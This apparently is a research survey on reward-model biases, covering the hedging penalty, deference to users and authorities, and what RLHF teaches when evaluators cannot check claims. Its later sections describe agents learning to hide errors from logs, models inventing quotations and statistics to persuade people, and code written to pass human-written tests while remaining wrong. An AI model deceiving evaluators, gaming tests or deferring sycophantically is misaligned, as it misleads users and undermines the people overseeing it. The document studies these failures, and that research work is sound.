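Skywork-Llama-8B, the leaderboard's top model, picked the right answer about 73% of the time when both answers were direct. Hedging the right answer lowered this to 46%, which is below chance. The OpenAssistant model had the smallest penalty, mainly because its accuracy was close to chance even without hedges. The bias also varied with the questions. AllenAI's model preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time on one set of general-knowledge questions, but only 6% of the time on mathematics.

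### Removing the hedging direction

The repair works on the reward model's activations, the list of numbers that it computes from a text just before it produces a score. Fein and colleagues collected these activations for hedged and direct versions of the same answers, took the average for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction p that stands for hedging:

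p = (mean h⁺ − mean h⁻) / ‖mean h⁺ − mean h⁻‖

Here h⁺ is the activation for a hedged answer and h⁻ the activation for a direct one. They then removed from each new activation h the part that lies along p, and passed the rest on for scoring:

h_null = h − α(pᵀh)p

Setting α to 1 removes that part completely. The reward model needs no retraining, and 500 questions from most of the sets were enough to find the direction.

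A reward model's last step is usually a weighted sum of the activations. When it is, the repair exactly cancels the average difference in score between the hedged and direct answers used to find p, because the average difference in their activations lies entirely along p. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one reflecting the wording and the other whether the answer is right, and the score is their sum. The hedging direction then lies along the first number, and the repair sets that number to zero.

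| Answer | Activation | Score | Activation after repair | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, right | (4, 3) | 7 | (0, 3) | 3 |
| Hedged, right | (1, 3) | 4 | (0, 3) | 3 |
| Hedged, wrong | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Direct, wrong | (4, 1) | 5 | (0, 1) | 1 |

Before the repair, a direct wrong answer outscores a hedged right one by 5 to 4. Afterwards, right answers always outscore wrong ones, but hedging no longer affects the score. This satisfies the desired order only because that order allows ties.

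Real activations are messier, and the repair did slightly better than this. Before the repair, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of a right answer 98% of the time on questions where it could pick out the right answer, and 94% of the time on questions where it couldn't. Afterwards, the figures were 65% and 39%. The model's preference for directness had been hiding some information about which right answers it could pick out.

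The repaired model still scores a correct answer higher with a needless hedge about a third of the time, even when it can identify the answer as correct. It scores a hedged wrong answer above a direct wrong one only 60% of the time, when the ideal is close to 100%. Removing a direction can make a reward model roughly neutral about hedges, but training it to favour hedges only when they are appropriate calls for calibrated reward modelling.

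General accuracy changed little. On RewardBench 2, the OpenAssistant model fell from 26.4% to 24.2%, and the other four changed by 0.6 points or less. The gap between the scores of good and bad responses shrank more, from 20.2 points to 5.2 in one Skywork model. Accuracy doesn't reflect this change because it depends only on which response scores higher, but training a policy depends on the size of the gap. Dividing every score by four has the same effect as making the KL penalty four times as strong, so a developer who kept the old KL coefficient β would get a policy that learned less from the reward model.

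Removing too much can also destroy useful information. In a separate test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked whether the label a reward model scored highest matched the model's accuracy. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, where removing half left it unchanged. When the removal was one and a half times full strength, the correlation was close to zero in all five models.

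### Why sycophancy resists the same repair

Fein and colleagues classify length, hedging and position as simple biases, which a reward model represents largely along one or a few directions. They classify sycophancy as complex, along with a preference for the writing style of particular language models. To test sycophancy, they took questions that each reward model got right and added a user's suggested answer. When the suggestion was wrong, the five reward models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time.

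Removing a direction for agreement with the user reduced harmful flips in many cases, but it usually reduced helpful ones too. On one set of reasoning questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B's harmful flips fell from 37% to 16% and its helpful flips from 57% to 17%. On mathematics, AllenAI's model's harmful flips rose from 76% to 89%, and its helpful flips fell from 96% to 28%. Shapira and colleagues found the same trade-off when they zeroed the weights that supported sycophancy in two small models.

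The researchers looked for the cause by training a simple classifier on the activations. It distinguished hedged answers from direct ones with an AUC of 0.81 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. After they removed a single direction, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.56, so that direction had accounted for almost all of the difference. For sycophancy, they used a classifier to distinguish agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one. Its AUC was only 0.49 to 0.77 even before they removed anything. The reward models seem to represent both kinds of agreement similarly, so a fix that removes one tends to remove the other.

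Wording alone is enough to tell hedged answers from direct ones, but telling good agreement from bad requires knowing whether the user is right. The matching test for hedging would be to separate hedges on wrong answers from hedges on right ones, and a simple classifier might do poorly on that too. Hedging probably looks simple partly because a reward model can ignore hedges without losing much accuracy. Ignoring users' suggestions would reduce accuracy more, because those suggestions are often evidence.

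The simple biases weren't all equally easy to remove either. On mathematics, removing the position directions cut the variation in the OpenAssistant model's accuracy across answer positions from 27.7 points to 4.3, but left Skywork-Llama-8B's at about 7.7.

### Corrections that overshoot

Earlier attempts to fix length bias show how a correction can go too far. Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to school mathematics problems and had a language model pad them from an average of 171 words to 477 without changing the answer. They measured how often each reward model preferred the padded correct solution to an incorrect one of ordinary length.

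The OpenAssistant model chose the correct solution 50% of the time when it was short and 84% of the time when it was padded, which is the familiar bias towards length. The newer models had the opposite bias. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and AllenAI's model chose the correct solution 81% of the time when it was short but only 56% when it was padded. It had learned to penalize length even when that meant picking a wrong answer.

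Projecting out a length direction raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on padded solutions to 76% and left its accuracy on short ones about the same. The OpenAssistant model's accuracy on padded solutions fell to 47%, close to chance, because its apparent skill had come from the length of the right answers.

Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B and subtracted points for every 100 tokens. Responses became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. One likely reason is that hedges take up space, though the paper's more general explanation is that optimisation shifts to other features that still raise the score.

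Without the length penalty, the same training didn't change the policy's expressed confidence. On the simplest account of how the bias spreads, confidence should have risen, since Skywork-Llama-8B penalises hedges heavily. The policy had already been through instruction training, so it may have used few hedges to begin with. Still, a biased reward model doesn't guarantee a more confident policy, and we need separate evidence to tell whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people.

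Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't show whether a repair removed a bias or just moved it, because the trained policy will write different responses. They reviewed 30 published repairs and found none with enough reported evidence to tell. The same doubt applies to the hedging repair, which Fein and colleagues tested only on existing answers, although they tested their length repair by having reward models pick the best of 64 new responses.

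### When a preference for directness is reasonable

Raters could fairly prefer a direct answer when it is right. Someone who asks for the capital of France gains nothing from the hedge in "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it's Paris". The ranking that Fein and colleagues propose lets a direct right answer score above a hedged right one. They object to reward models that score a hedged right answer below a direct wrong one.

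A rater who can't check the answers has more reason to prefer unhedged ones than a rater who can, since a hedge is some evidence of error. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open models factual questions without prompting them to express any doubt. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged answers.

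Suppose a rater sees one hedged and one direct answer from models like these and knows only that exactly one is right. If the two answers are otherwise independent, the odds are about 2.6 to 1 that the direct one is right. In the Bradley–Terry formula, those odds correspond to a gap of about one point. The OpenAssistant model's gap was 5.9 points, or odds of about 360 to 1. The two gaps come from different models and questions, but the comparison suggests that a reasonable preference for directness would be much weaker than the one this reward model learned.

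Overall, tone is also a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. Three-quarters of the wrong answers in the study by Sadi and colleagues had no hedge. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, a rater who picked the more tentative one as wrong, and tossed a coin for ties, would be correct only 56% of the time. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) likewise found only a weak relationship between how assertive a model's explanations sounded and how certain the model was internally.

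Another reason to keep some penalty on hedging is that without one, a policy can exploit the evaluator by hedging everything. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, guards against this by allowing each caption a certain number of uncertain phrases without penalty, with longer captions allowed more. Each phrase beyond that limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it by 39%. Unlike a flat penalty on every hedge, this lets a model express occasional doubt without losing reward.

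Overconfidence may do more harm than underconfidence, however. In one version of Zhou's trivia game, five of the AI's first 20 replies were confident but wrong, while in another, five were hedged but right. All later replies were worded correctly, confident when right and hedged when wrong. On correctly worded replies, players with the underconfident AI made the right choice 98% of the time, compared with 86% for players with the overconfident one. The overconfident replies also made players more willing to rely on hedged answers, even though every hedged answer in that version was wrong.

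## Do models give way to people who say they are experts?

Language models often adopt a user's wrong answer, but a user who claims expertise seems to persuade them no more than one who claims to be a beginner. Expertise matters more when the prompt attributes the answer to somebody else, such as a professor or a physician. Most of the evidence comes from models answering questions rather than grading answers, although expert labels also affected GPT-4o's verdicts as a grader.

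### Two findings that seem to conflict

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven small open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Each prompt included a user's incorrect opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. Some of this isn't persuasion, because a model guessing among four options would pick the user's a quarter of the time.

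In other prompts, the user claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced practitioner in the subject. Wang and colleagues report that the claimed level changed agreement by at most 4.4 points in any model, although their full results include a 7.2-point spread for one model, Pythia. Average agreement was nearly the same for beginners (62.8%) and advanced users (62.3%).

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, found that an endorser's rank strongly affected models' answers. They gave 11 open models exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, and added a line such as "A Professor thinks the answer is B". The endorser had one of four ranks and supported the right answer in some prompts and a wrong one in others. The table shows how these endorsements changed the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B on one medical set, where it scored 54.3% without them.

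| Who endorses an answer | Change when the endorsement is right | Change when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

The model also became more confident in its answers when the physician was wrong. Its accuracy fell when a first-year student endorsed the right answer, perhaps because it treated the student's low rank as evidence that the answer was wrong.

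The unaided scores in this study are not a reliable baseline for every model. Qwen-2.5-14B gained 18 points on the same questions when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer. Bad advice shouldn't help, so the model's unaided score was probably too low, perhaps because the researchers read answers from the probabilities of the option letters. Comparing the ranks with each other avoids this problem, and Qwen still scored lower as the endorser's rank rose. Its gain shrank from 18 points to 15 and then 9, and became a loss of 6 points with the physician.

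Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave models trivia questions along with a wrong answer, which came either from a "verified source" or from a user who said "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure". The source raised Grok-4.20's rate of wrong answers by 80 points, and the user raised it by 1. For GPT-5.4 the changes were +35 and −3, and for the open model GPT-OSS-20B they were +79 and +21. The gap was much smaller for Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1. The two cues had similar effects on OLMo-2, and neither had much effect on Gemini-3.1-Pro. The cues differ in more than the speaker, though, since "verified" implies that somebody checked the answer and "pretty sure" is a mild hedge.

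### Who speaks explains most of the difference

The results could differ because of who speaks, how the prompt states their expertise, or how unsure the models were. Wang and colleagues also ran a condition that helps to separate these explanations. It used the same descriptions of expertise in the third person, so that "they" held the opinion instead of "I". The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

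| Model | User, beginner | User, advanced | Third party, beginner | Third party, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.0% | 39.5% | 23.5% | 34.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.7% | 45.8% | 23.9% | 35.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 62.6% | 61.9% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B-Instruct | 77.9% | 77.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 51.3% | 58.5% | 45.8% | 47.9% |
| OPT-6.7B | 65.0% | 64.3% | 43.1% | 42.7% |
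| Falcon-7B | 91.2% | 88.1% | 77.0% | 70.6% |

In the four models with instruction training (the top four rows), a third party's expertise raised agreement by 6 to 11 points, while a user's expertise did not change it or lowered it slightly. The models and questions were the same in both conditions, so the models' initial uncertainty can't explain the difference. The descriptions were also nearly the same, so the most likely cause is whether the speaker was the user or a third party. The other three models showed no consistent pattern.

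The table also suggests that the main fault is failing to discount users who admit they know little. Qwen2.5 adopted a wrong answer 43% of the time when it came from a user who claimed to be a beginner, but only 34% of the time when it came from an advanced third party.

Wording affects how far a third party moves a model. When Kumar and Chopra varied the note attached to a wrong answer, Gemma-4 was wrong about 13% of the time with a hedged note and 21% with an assertive one. A weak version of the verified-source note raised the rate to 66%, and the most authoritative version added only one percentage point. Claiming that somebody had checked the answer had a much larger effect than sounding confident, though the model had no way to confirm the claim.

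Shapira and colleagues found that frontier models followed a wrong answer more often when it came from the user than when it came from an unnamed third party. But when a user and a professor endorsed different wrong answers in the same prompt, models that changed their answer mostly adopted the professor's. Smaller models may weigh the two differently. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that a user who insisted on an answer had more influence than a professor in most of the models they tested with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

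None of these studies compares how a frontier model responds to users who do and don't claim expertise, so the finding about users' credentials rests on small models. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes one of its experiments as a test of the user's expertise, but the prompt quotes a third party, either an attending physician or a panel of economists. Models were more likely to give way when the prompt quoted these authorities, which fits the other results on third parties.

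### Agreeing with users and trusting sources are partly separate

Kumar and Chopra looked for the two tendencies inside open models, using the same kind of repair Fein and colleagues used for hedging in reward models. They found a source direction from prompts where a source endorsed a wrong answer and a user direction from prompts where a user did. They then removed one direction at a time and measured the change in how often the model accepted the wrong answer.

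| Model | Direction removed | Change when a source endorses the answer | Change when a user endorses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 points | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing the user direction mainly affected agreement with users, and removing the source direction mainly affected trust in sources. The effects were less distinct in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users about as much as removing the user direction did. In a fourth model, OLMo-2, removing a control direction that represents the model's assistant persona affected trust in sources as much as removing the source direction did, so the test provides little evidence about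 that model.

The two directions have different effects even though they are nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.99. This weakens Wang and colleagues' explanation for their result, which is that models do not represent a user's expertise at all. They base this on the overlap between activations for beginners, intermediates and experts, which have similarities of 0.90 to 0.997. But a small difference between activations can still change behaviour, so the overlap doesn't prove that the information is missing.

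Shapira and colleagues repeated their search for 1,000 weights that support sycophancy, this time using only claims from reliable sources. About a third of the new set had also been in the original one. Repeating the original, user-based selection with different examples recovered much more of that set, 70% to 85%. The most likely explanation is that part of a model's response is the same for any endorsement and a smaller part depends on who gave it. Training a model to agree less with users could then leave its trust in sources largely intact, as the results for Grok-4.20 suggest.

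### Unsure models give way more often

Guo and colleagues measured uncertainty by asking each of seven models the same question many times and recording how its answers spread across the options. If p is the share of samples that chose a given option, the uncertainty in bits is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A model that always gives the same answer has H = 0, and one that splits evenly between two answers has H = 1. After the model chose among four options, the researchers offered a fifth, which was always wrong, and asked the model to choose again.

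On economics questions, the models switched an average of 10.1% of the time when H was 0 and 37.6% when H was above 0. The rate rose from 7.0% to 77.2% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 5.5% to 21.9% for GPT-5.4. The average increase was smaller in other subjects, at 11 to 14 percentage points, and OLMo-3.1 showed no increase on business questions. GPT-5.4 also switched more often when the fifth option was plausible.

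Guo and colleagues call a switch at H = 0 "pure sycophancy", which seems too strong. In their main test, they used a neutral prompt to ask the model to consider another option, without saying anyone believed it. Some of these switches may be ordinary reconsideration or a response to being asked twice.

Yao and colleagues separate a claim's influence from the firmness of the model's original answer. They compare the probabilities of the two answers before and after the claim appears:

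gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap before the claim − gap after it

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push from the claim is at least as large as the original gap between the two answers. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested one 10%, a gap of 2.1 in natural log probability. A push of 2.5 changes its answer. The same push would not change the answer of a model that starts at 98% and 0.5%, a gap of 5.3, even though the claim has moved both models equally far.

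Post-training widened the lead of a model's first choice over its second by a factor of about 2 to 20. A released model can therefore look less sycophantic than the pretrained model it came from, even if it gives the user's claim just as much weight. The wider lead also makes its wrong answers harder to correct.

### Where in training deference appears

Yao and colleagues applied these measures to 13 versions of open models from five families, ranging from base models, which have had only pretraining, to the released versions. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. The researchers also tested ten comparisons, such as a professor against a stranger who is usually wrong, on four sets of questions. Each base model and its released descendant ranked the two sources the same way in 196 of 200 cases.

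Models mostly started giving way in conversation after pretraining. When a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models kept at least 80% of the correct answers they held at almost every level of firmness. The released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly.

Naming an alternative answer had a stronger effect. Models with later training followed "I think the answer is B" on 12% to 52% of the questions they would otherwise have got right when it came before the question, and on 61% to 100% when it came as a reply to their answer. OLMo-2 abandoned all of its firmest answers, while Qwen2.5-Instruct abandoned about a quarter. A model that responds to evidence should give up firm answers less readily than weak ones, so OLMo-2 seems to be simply complying.

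Preference training does not consistently make models more likely to give way. In the Tülu-3 family, models gave way most after supervised fine-tuning, where they learn from example answers, and less after preference training. In OLMo-2, the tendency grew at both stages. People who disagree about where sycophancy comes from may be measuring different behaviours. A single wrong claim in a prompt already changes a base model's answer, but an objection in conversation mostly doesn't.

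### How much deference is reasonable?

Some of this behaviour is ordinary updating on information in the context, since even a professor's unsupported opinion is weak evidence. Shapira and colleagues support this reading with a test in which they told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's wrong claim shifted the models' answers about equally in both cases, and separate checks showed that the models understood who would see their answers. This is evidence that the models weren't flattering a particular reader, though a habit of agreeing, learned in training, could persist when no user is watching.

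Suppose a speaker is right with probability a on questions with n options, and their mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options. By Bayes' rule, their endorsement should multiply the odds of the named option against any other by:

a(n − 1) / (1 − a)

With four options, a speaker who is right 90% of the time has a ratio of 27, so their endorsement of an option should push the model toward it by 3.3 on the scale Yao and colleagues use. A speaker who is right 25% of the time is no better than chance and should have no effect. One who is right 5% of the time has a ratio of 0.16, so their endorsement should push the model away from the option by about 1.8.

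In the released OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, a professor's endorsement pushed the model 2 to 4 units further toward the option it named than the neutral sentence "One of the listed options is B" did. That extra push would suit a speaker who is right 71% to 95% of the time, which is plausible for a professor. Endorsements from a user the models knew nothing about got a similar extra push, which is harder to justify. The clearest error involved a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Later training made models discount this stranger slightly, but no speaker's endorsement ever pushed a model away from the option it named. The neutral sentence had at least half the professor's effect, so much of the apparent deference is a response to seeing an option's letter.

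A test with unreliable sources has to account for the number of answer options. Shapira and colleagues gave sources a stated accuracy of 20%, 50% or 90%, and models followed the more accurate ones more often. Their questions came from MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options. With ten options, a source that is right 20% of the time gives a likelihood ratio of 2.25 in favour of its answer, so a model that moves slightly towards that answer is behaving correctly. The source's choice would be evidence against its answer only if the source were right less than 10% of the time.

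Comparing the effects of true and false endorsements shows whether deference helps overall. In the medical example from Mammen and colleagues, the physician's endorsement raised DeepSeek's accuracy by 38.1 points when it was correct and lowered it by 35.6 points when it was wrong. Deferring to the physician therefore improves accuracy overall if physicians are right on more than about 48% of such questions. If they were right 90% of the time, the model's accuracy would rise from 54% to about 85%. An experiment with equal numbers of true and false endorsements tests the model with a physician who is right half the time, but most people would expect a physician to be right more often than that.

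The calculation assumes that the physician is real. If half of all such labels were fakes that always promoted a wrong answer, and the genuine physicians were right 90% of the time, the endorsement's ratio would fall from 27 to about 2.5. A credential that deserves weight in a hospital's own records may deserve almost none in text written by the system being evaluated.

In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) try to measure only unwarranted agreement. They wrote about 11,000 prompts on 349 factual claims, varied how strongly the user seemed to believe each claim, and screened out prompts that offered new evidence. LLM judges then estimated how much belief each prompt and each reply expressed. The score is 100 times the slope of the reply's log-odds on the user's, so a model that ignores the user's stance scores 0.

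Among flagship models in August 2026, scores in conversation ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. If a model scoring 28 gave replies centred on 50%, its belief in a claim would rise from about 40% to 60% when the user's belief rose from 20% to 80%. The scores depend partly on the prompts, which were written by two models. Every model tested scored 8 to 22 points higher on the prompts written by one than on those written by the other.

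When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, the flagship models' scores rose to between 17 and 70, and Claude Fable 5 scored 19. Botas and colleagues kept only tasks where the truth of the claim clearly mattered, so the models should have questioned it. Grading is also an assigned task, so these higher scores may better indicate how LLM judges would behave, although the benchmark didn't test grading.

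### Removing deference from inside the model

Steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs, can reduce deference considerably. Mammen and colleagues built a steering direction from pairs of correct answers, one in a professor's style and one in a high-school student's, with no mention of who wrote them. When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, subtracting this direction brought accuracy back towards its unaided level. The direction came only from style, so models may represent an expert's way of writing and an expert's title in related ways.

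They don't report what the same steering did when the physician was right. If it removed all of the physician's influence, DeepSeek's accuracy in the earlier example would rise by 35.6 points when the physician endorsed a wrong answer and fall by 38.1 points when the physician endorsed the right one.

Kumar and Chopra's study has the same gap. Removing an authority direction from Qwen3.5 cut its acceptance of a verified source's wrong answers from 42.7% to 5.2%. The effect was smaller in GPT-OSS (59.9% to 44.0%) and the two OLMo models, and Gemma-4 barely changed. A standard steering method for sycophancy had a much smaller effect on Qwen3.5, lowering its trust in wrong sources by 11 points, though on a different measure.

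The experiments did not test whether the models could still learn from correct sources. The authority direction is the average effect of right and wrong endorsements, so removing it probably weakens the influence of both. Scores on two general benchmarks showed no clear loss, but the samples were small enough that they could have missed a drop of 6 to 14 points. Ordinary benchmark questions also have no outside source for the model to rely on.

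The strongest evidence of a cost comes from the pruning experiment by Shapira and colleagues, which made two small models accept fewer corrections from reliable sources. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would raise the loss ℓ on sycophantic replies, and so make those replies less likely:

predicted change in loss ≈ −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for neutral questions and general instructions, then zeroed the 1,000 highest-scoring weights among the rest. They used no examples of reliable sources to select these weights, so the loss of useful corrections was a side effect. The pruned models could still learn the meaning of arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, which suggests that pruning only damaged how they handled claims about the answer.

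Further training might separate good deference from bad better than deleting weights does. Yao and colleagues say a model should keep a firm answer when a user objects without giving a reason, give more weight to credible speakers than to discredited ones, and yield less as its own answer gets firmer. None of their 13 model versions had all three properties, but each property appeared in at least one.

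## What does a model learn when its evaluator cannot check its claims?

In theory, a model whose evaluator can't check its claims learns to look good, even when that means doing worse work. In experiments, models have become more convincing without becoming more correct, but the best-known experiment gave its models little chance to become more correct. It is still unclear how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Reward models' penalty on hedging mostly changes how a policy words its answers, whereas an evaluator's lack of evidence can also change what the policy does.

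### When the evaluator sees only the log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF teaches when the evaluator sees only part of what an agent did. Their evaluator forms a belief about the rest and, given two runs, tends to pick the one with the higher expected value under that belief. A reward model fitted to these choices therefore learns how good a run looks:

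G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′), summed over every possible run s′

Here s is the run that took place, o is the part of it the evaluator saw, and G(s′) is the true value of run s′. B(s′ | o) is the probability the evaluator assigns to s′ after seeing o.

In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. The evaluator sees only the log. After installing the driver, the agent can stop, install CUDA with normal logging, or install it with error messages suppressed, so that a failure doesn't appear in the log. Installing both is worth 11 points, and stopping after the driver is worth 1. A visible failure is worth −4 and a hidden one −5, because the user also dislikes the hiding.

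Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. An evaluator who sees a log with no mention of CUDA thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped or to have hidden a failure. The evaluator therefore values the log at −2, the average of 1 and −5.

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
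| Installs CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

The user is best off when errors stay visible, but training selects the policy that hides them. The evaluator knows about this trick and suspects it half the time. Hiding errors still works better for the policy because a log with no errors might mean that the agent stopped, which is much better than a visible failure. If r is the extra penalty for hiding, the evaluator's suspicion has to exceed 5/(5 + r) before the policy does better by leaving errors visible. That threshold is 83% when r is 1 and 100% when there is no extra penalty.

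An evaluator who knew that this policy hid every failure would value a silent log at −5, so hiding failures would no longer increase the policy's reward. Lang and colleagues show more generally that the problem disappears if the evaluator knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about it. Milgrom's buyers, who assume the worst about a silent salesman, are in much the same position. Real evaluators don't know the exact policy because it keeps changing during training, while the reward model is learned from choices that reflect what people believed about an earlier version.

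The general result follows from an identity:

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

J is a policy's true average value, and J_obs is its average value to the evaluator. E⁺ is the average amount by which the evaluator overrates the policy's runs, and E⁻ is the average amount by which it underrates them, so J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻. The policy that training selects has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so J_obs − J is larger. This means E⁺ must be larger or E⁻ must be smaller. Lang and colleagues call the increase in E⁺ deceptive inflation. In the CUDA example, E⁺ rises from 0 to 1.5. "Deceptive" refers only to the effect on the evaluator's beliefs, and the proof doesn't show whether the model intends that effect.

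The second case, overjustification, means giving up real value to make good work visible or to avoid suspicion. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The agent should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1, but stopping leaves a silent log, which the evaluator values at −4.4. Attempting CUDA with errors visible is worth −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly. Because the attempt scores higher than stopping, training teaches the agent to try an installation that will probably fail, so an evaluator who distrusts everything they can't check also gets worse work.

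The theorem assumes unlimited comparison data and a log that always looks the same for the same run. It doesn't estimate how large either effect is in practice. It also leaves out agents that report their own results to the evaluator, because it assumes that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the computer. An agent that can write "CUDA installed successfully" has one more option, and it may face no penalty for using it.

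### Can training allow for what the evaluator missed?

Standard RLHF treats the evaluator's choices as if the evaluator had seen everything that happened. Lang and colleagues tried a version that accounts for what the evaluator saw and believed. In four simulated cases, standard RLHF never found the best policy. The adjusted version found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

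The adjusted version failed on the case in the table above. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so we can't tell from the evaluator's choices how much they value each kind of success separately. A reward model that assigns an enormous value to success with errors suppressed fits those choices as well as the correct model does, and more comparisons of the same logs wouldn't rule it out.

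The adjustment also requires a description of the evaluator's beliefs. The researchers had one in the simulations because they had written the evaluator. Nobody has one for a real person reading a long log, and beliefs differ between people. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the description cause only small errors in the learned values, but this holds only if a perfect description would have been enough to recover those values.

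### More convincing but no more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for deceptive inflation with human evaluators. They trained small models either to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for their choice, or to write a program that solves a puzzle. They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF, without saying which were which.

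The reading task had 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had the passage and three minutes per question. The programming task had 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. The general one learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The task-specific one learned from people's judgments of arguments like these. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This imitated people in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

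| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than a coin toss. They put in at least as much effort as before. On the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

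The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but did so more convincingly after. Before RLHF, it sometimes invented irrelevant quotations, or began an argument defending one answer and ended it defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and the invented quotations fit them. One evaluator approved a wrong answer and cited the model's made-up statistics as a reason.

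The later programs were harder to read and better at passing the kinds of tests people write. One passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same puzzle passed 58.3% of them, but its layout was clear enough for the evaluator to find the mistake.

Wen and colleagues also ran a control with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. On a subset of 160 questions, correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong outputs that people approved rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, the arguments were often unconvincing and evaluators tended to answer "unsure", since nothing had rewarded the model for arguing well. Optimisation therefore makes a model misleading only when the reward favours persuasion.

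### A reward model that never saw the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code and concluded that the reading models had almost no way to learn to be right. They don't dispute that optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the experiment shows how strong that incentive is in normal training.

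The reward model was given the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the story, so it could judge only whether the argument sounded right. The policy rarely had enough of the story either, because the code cut passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word pieces, to fewer than 500. When Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, it judged that about 86% to 88% of the examples could not be answered from the remaining text.

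Given these figures, even a policy that was always right when the text sufficed, and guessed between the two options otherwise, would be only about 57% accurate. The original models stayed near 50%. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, their models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. When neither a policy nor its evaluator can tell which answer is right, the policy can still raise the score its evaluator gives it by arguing better.

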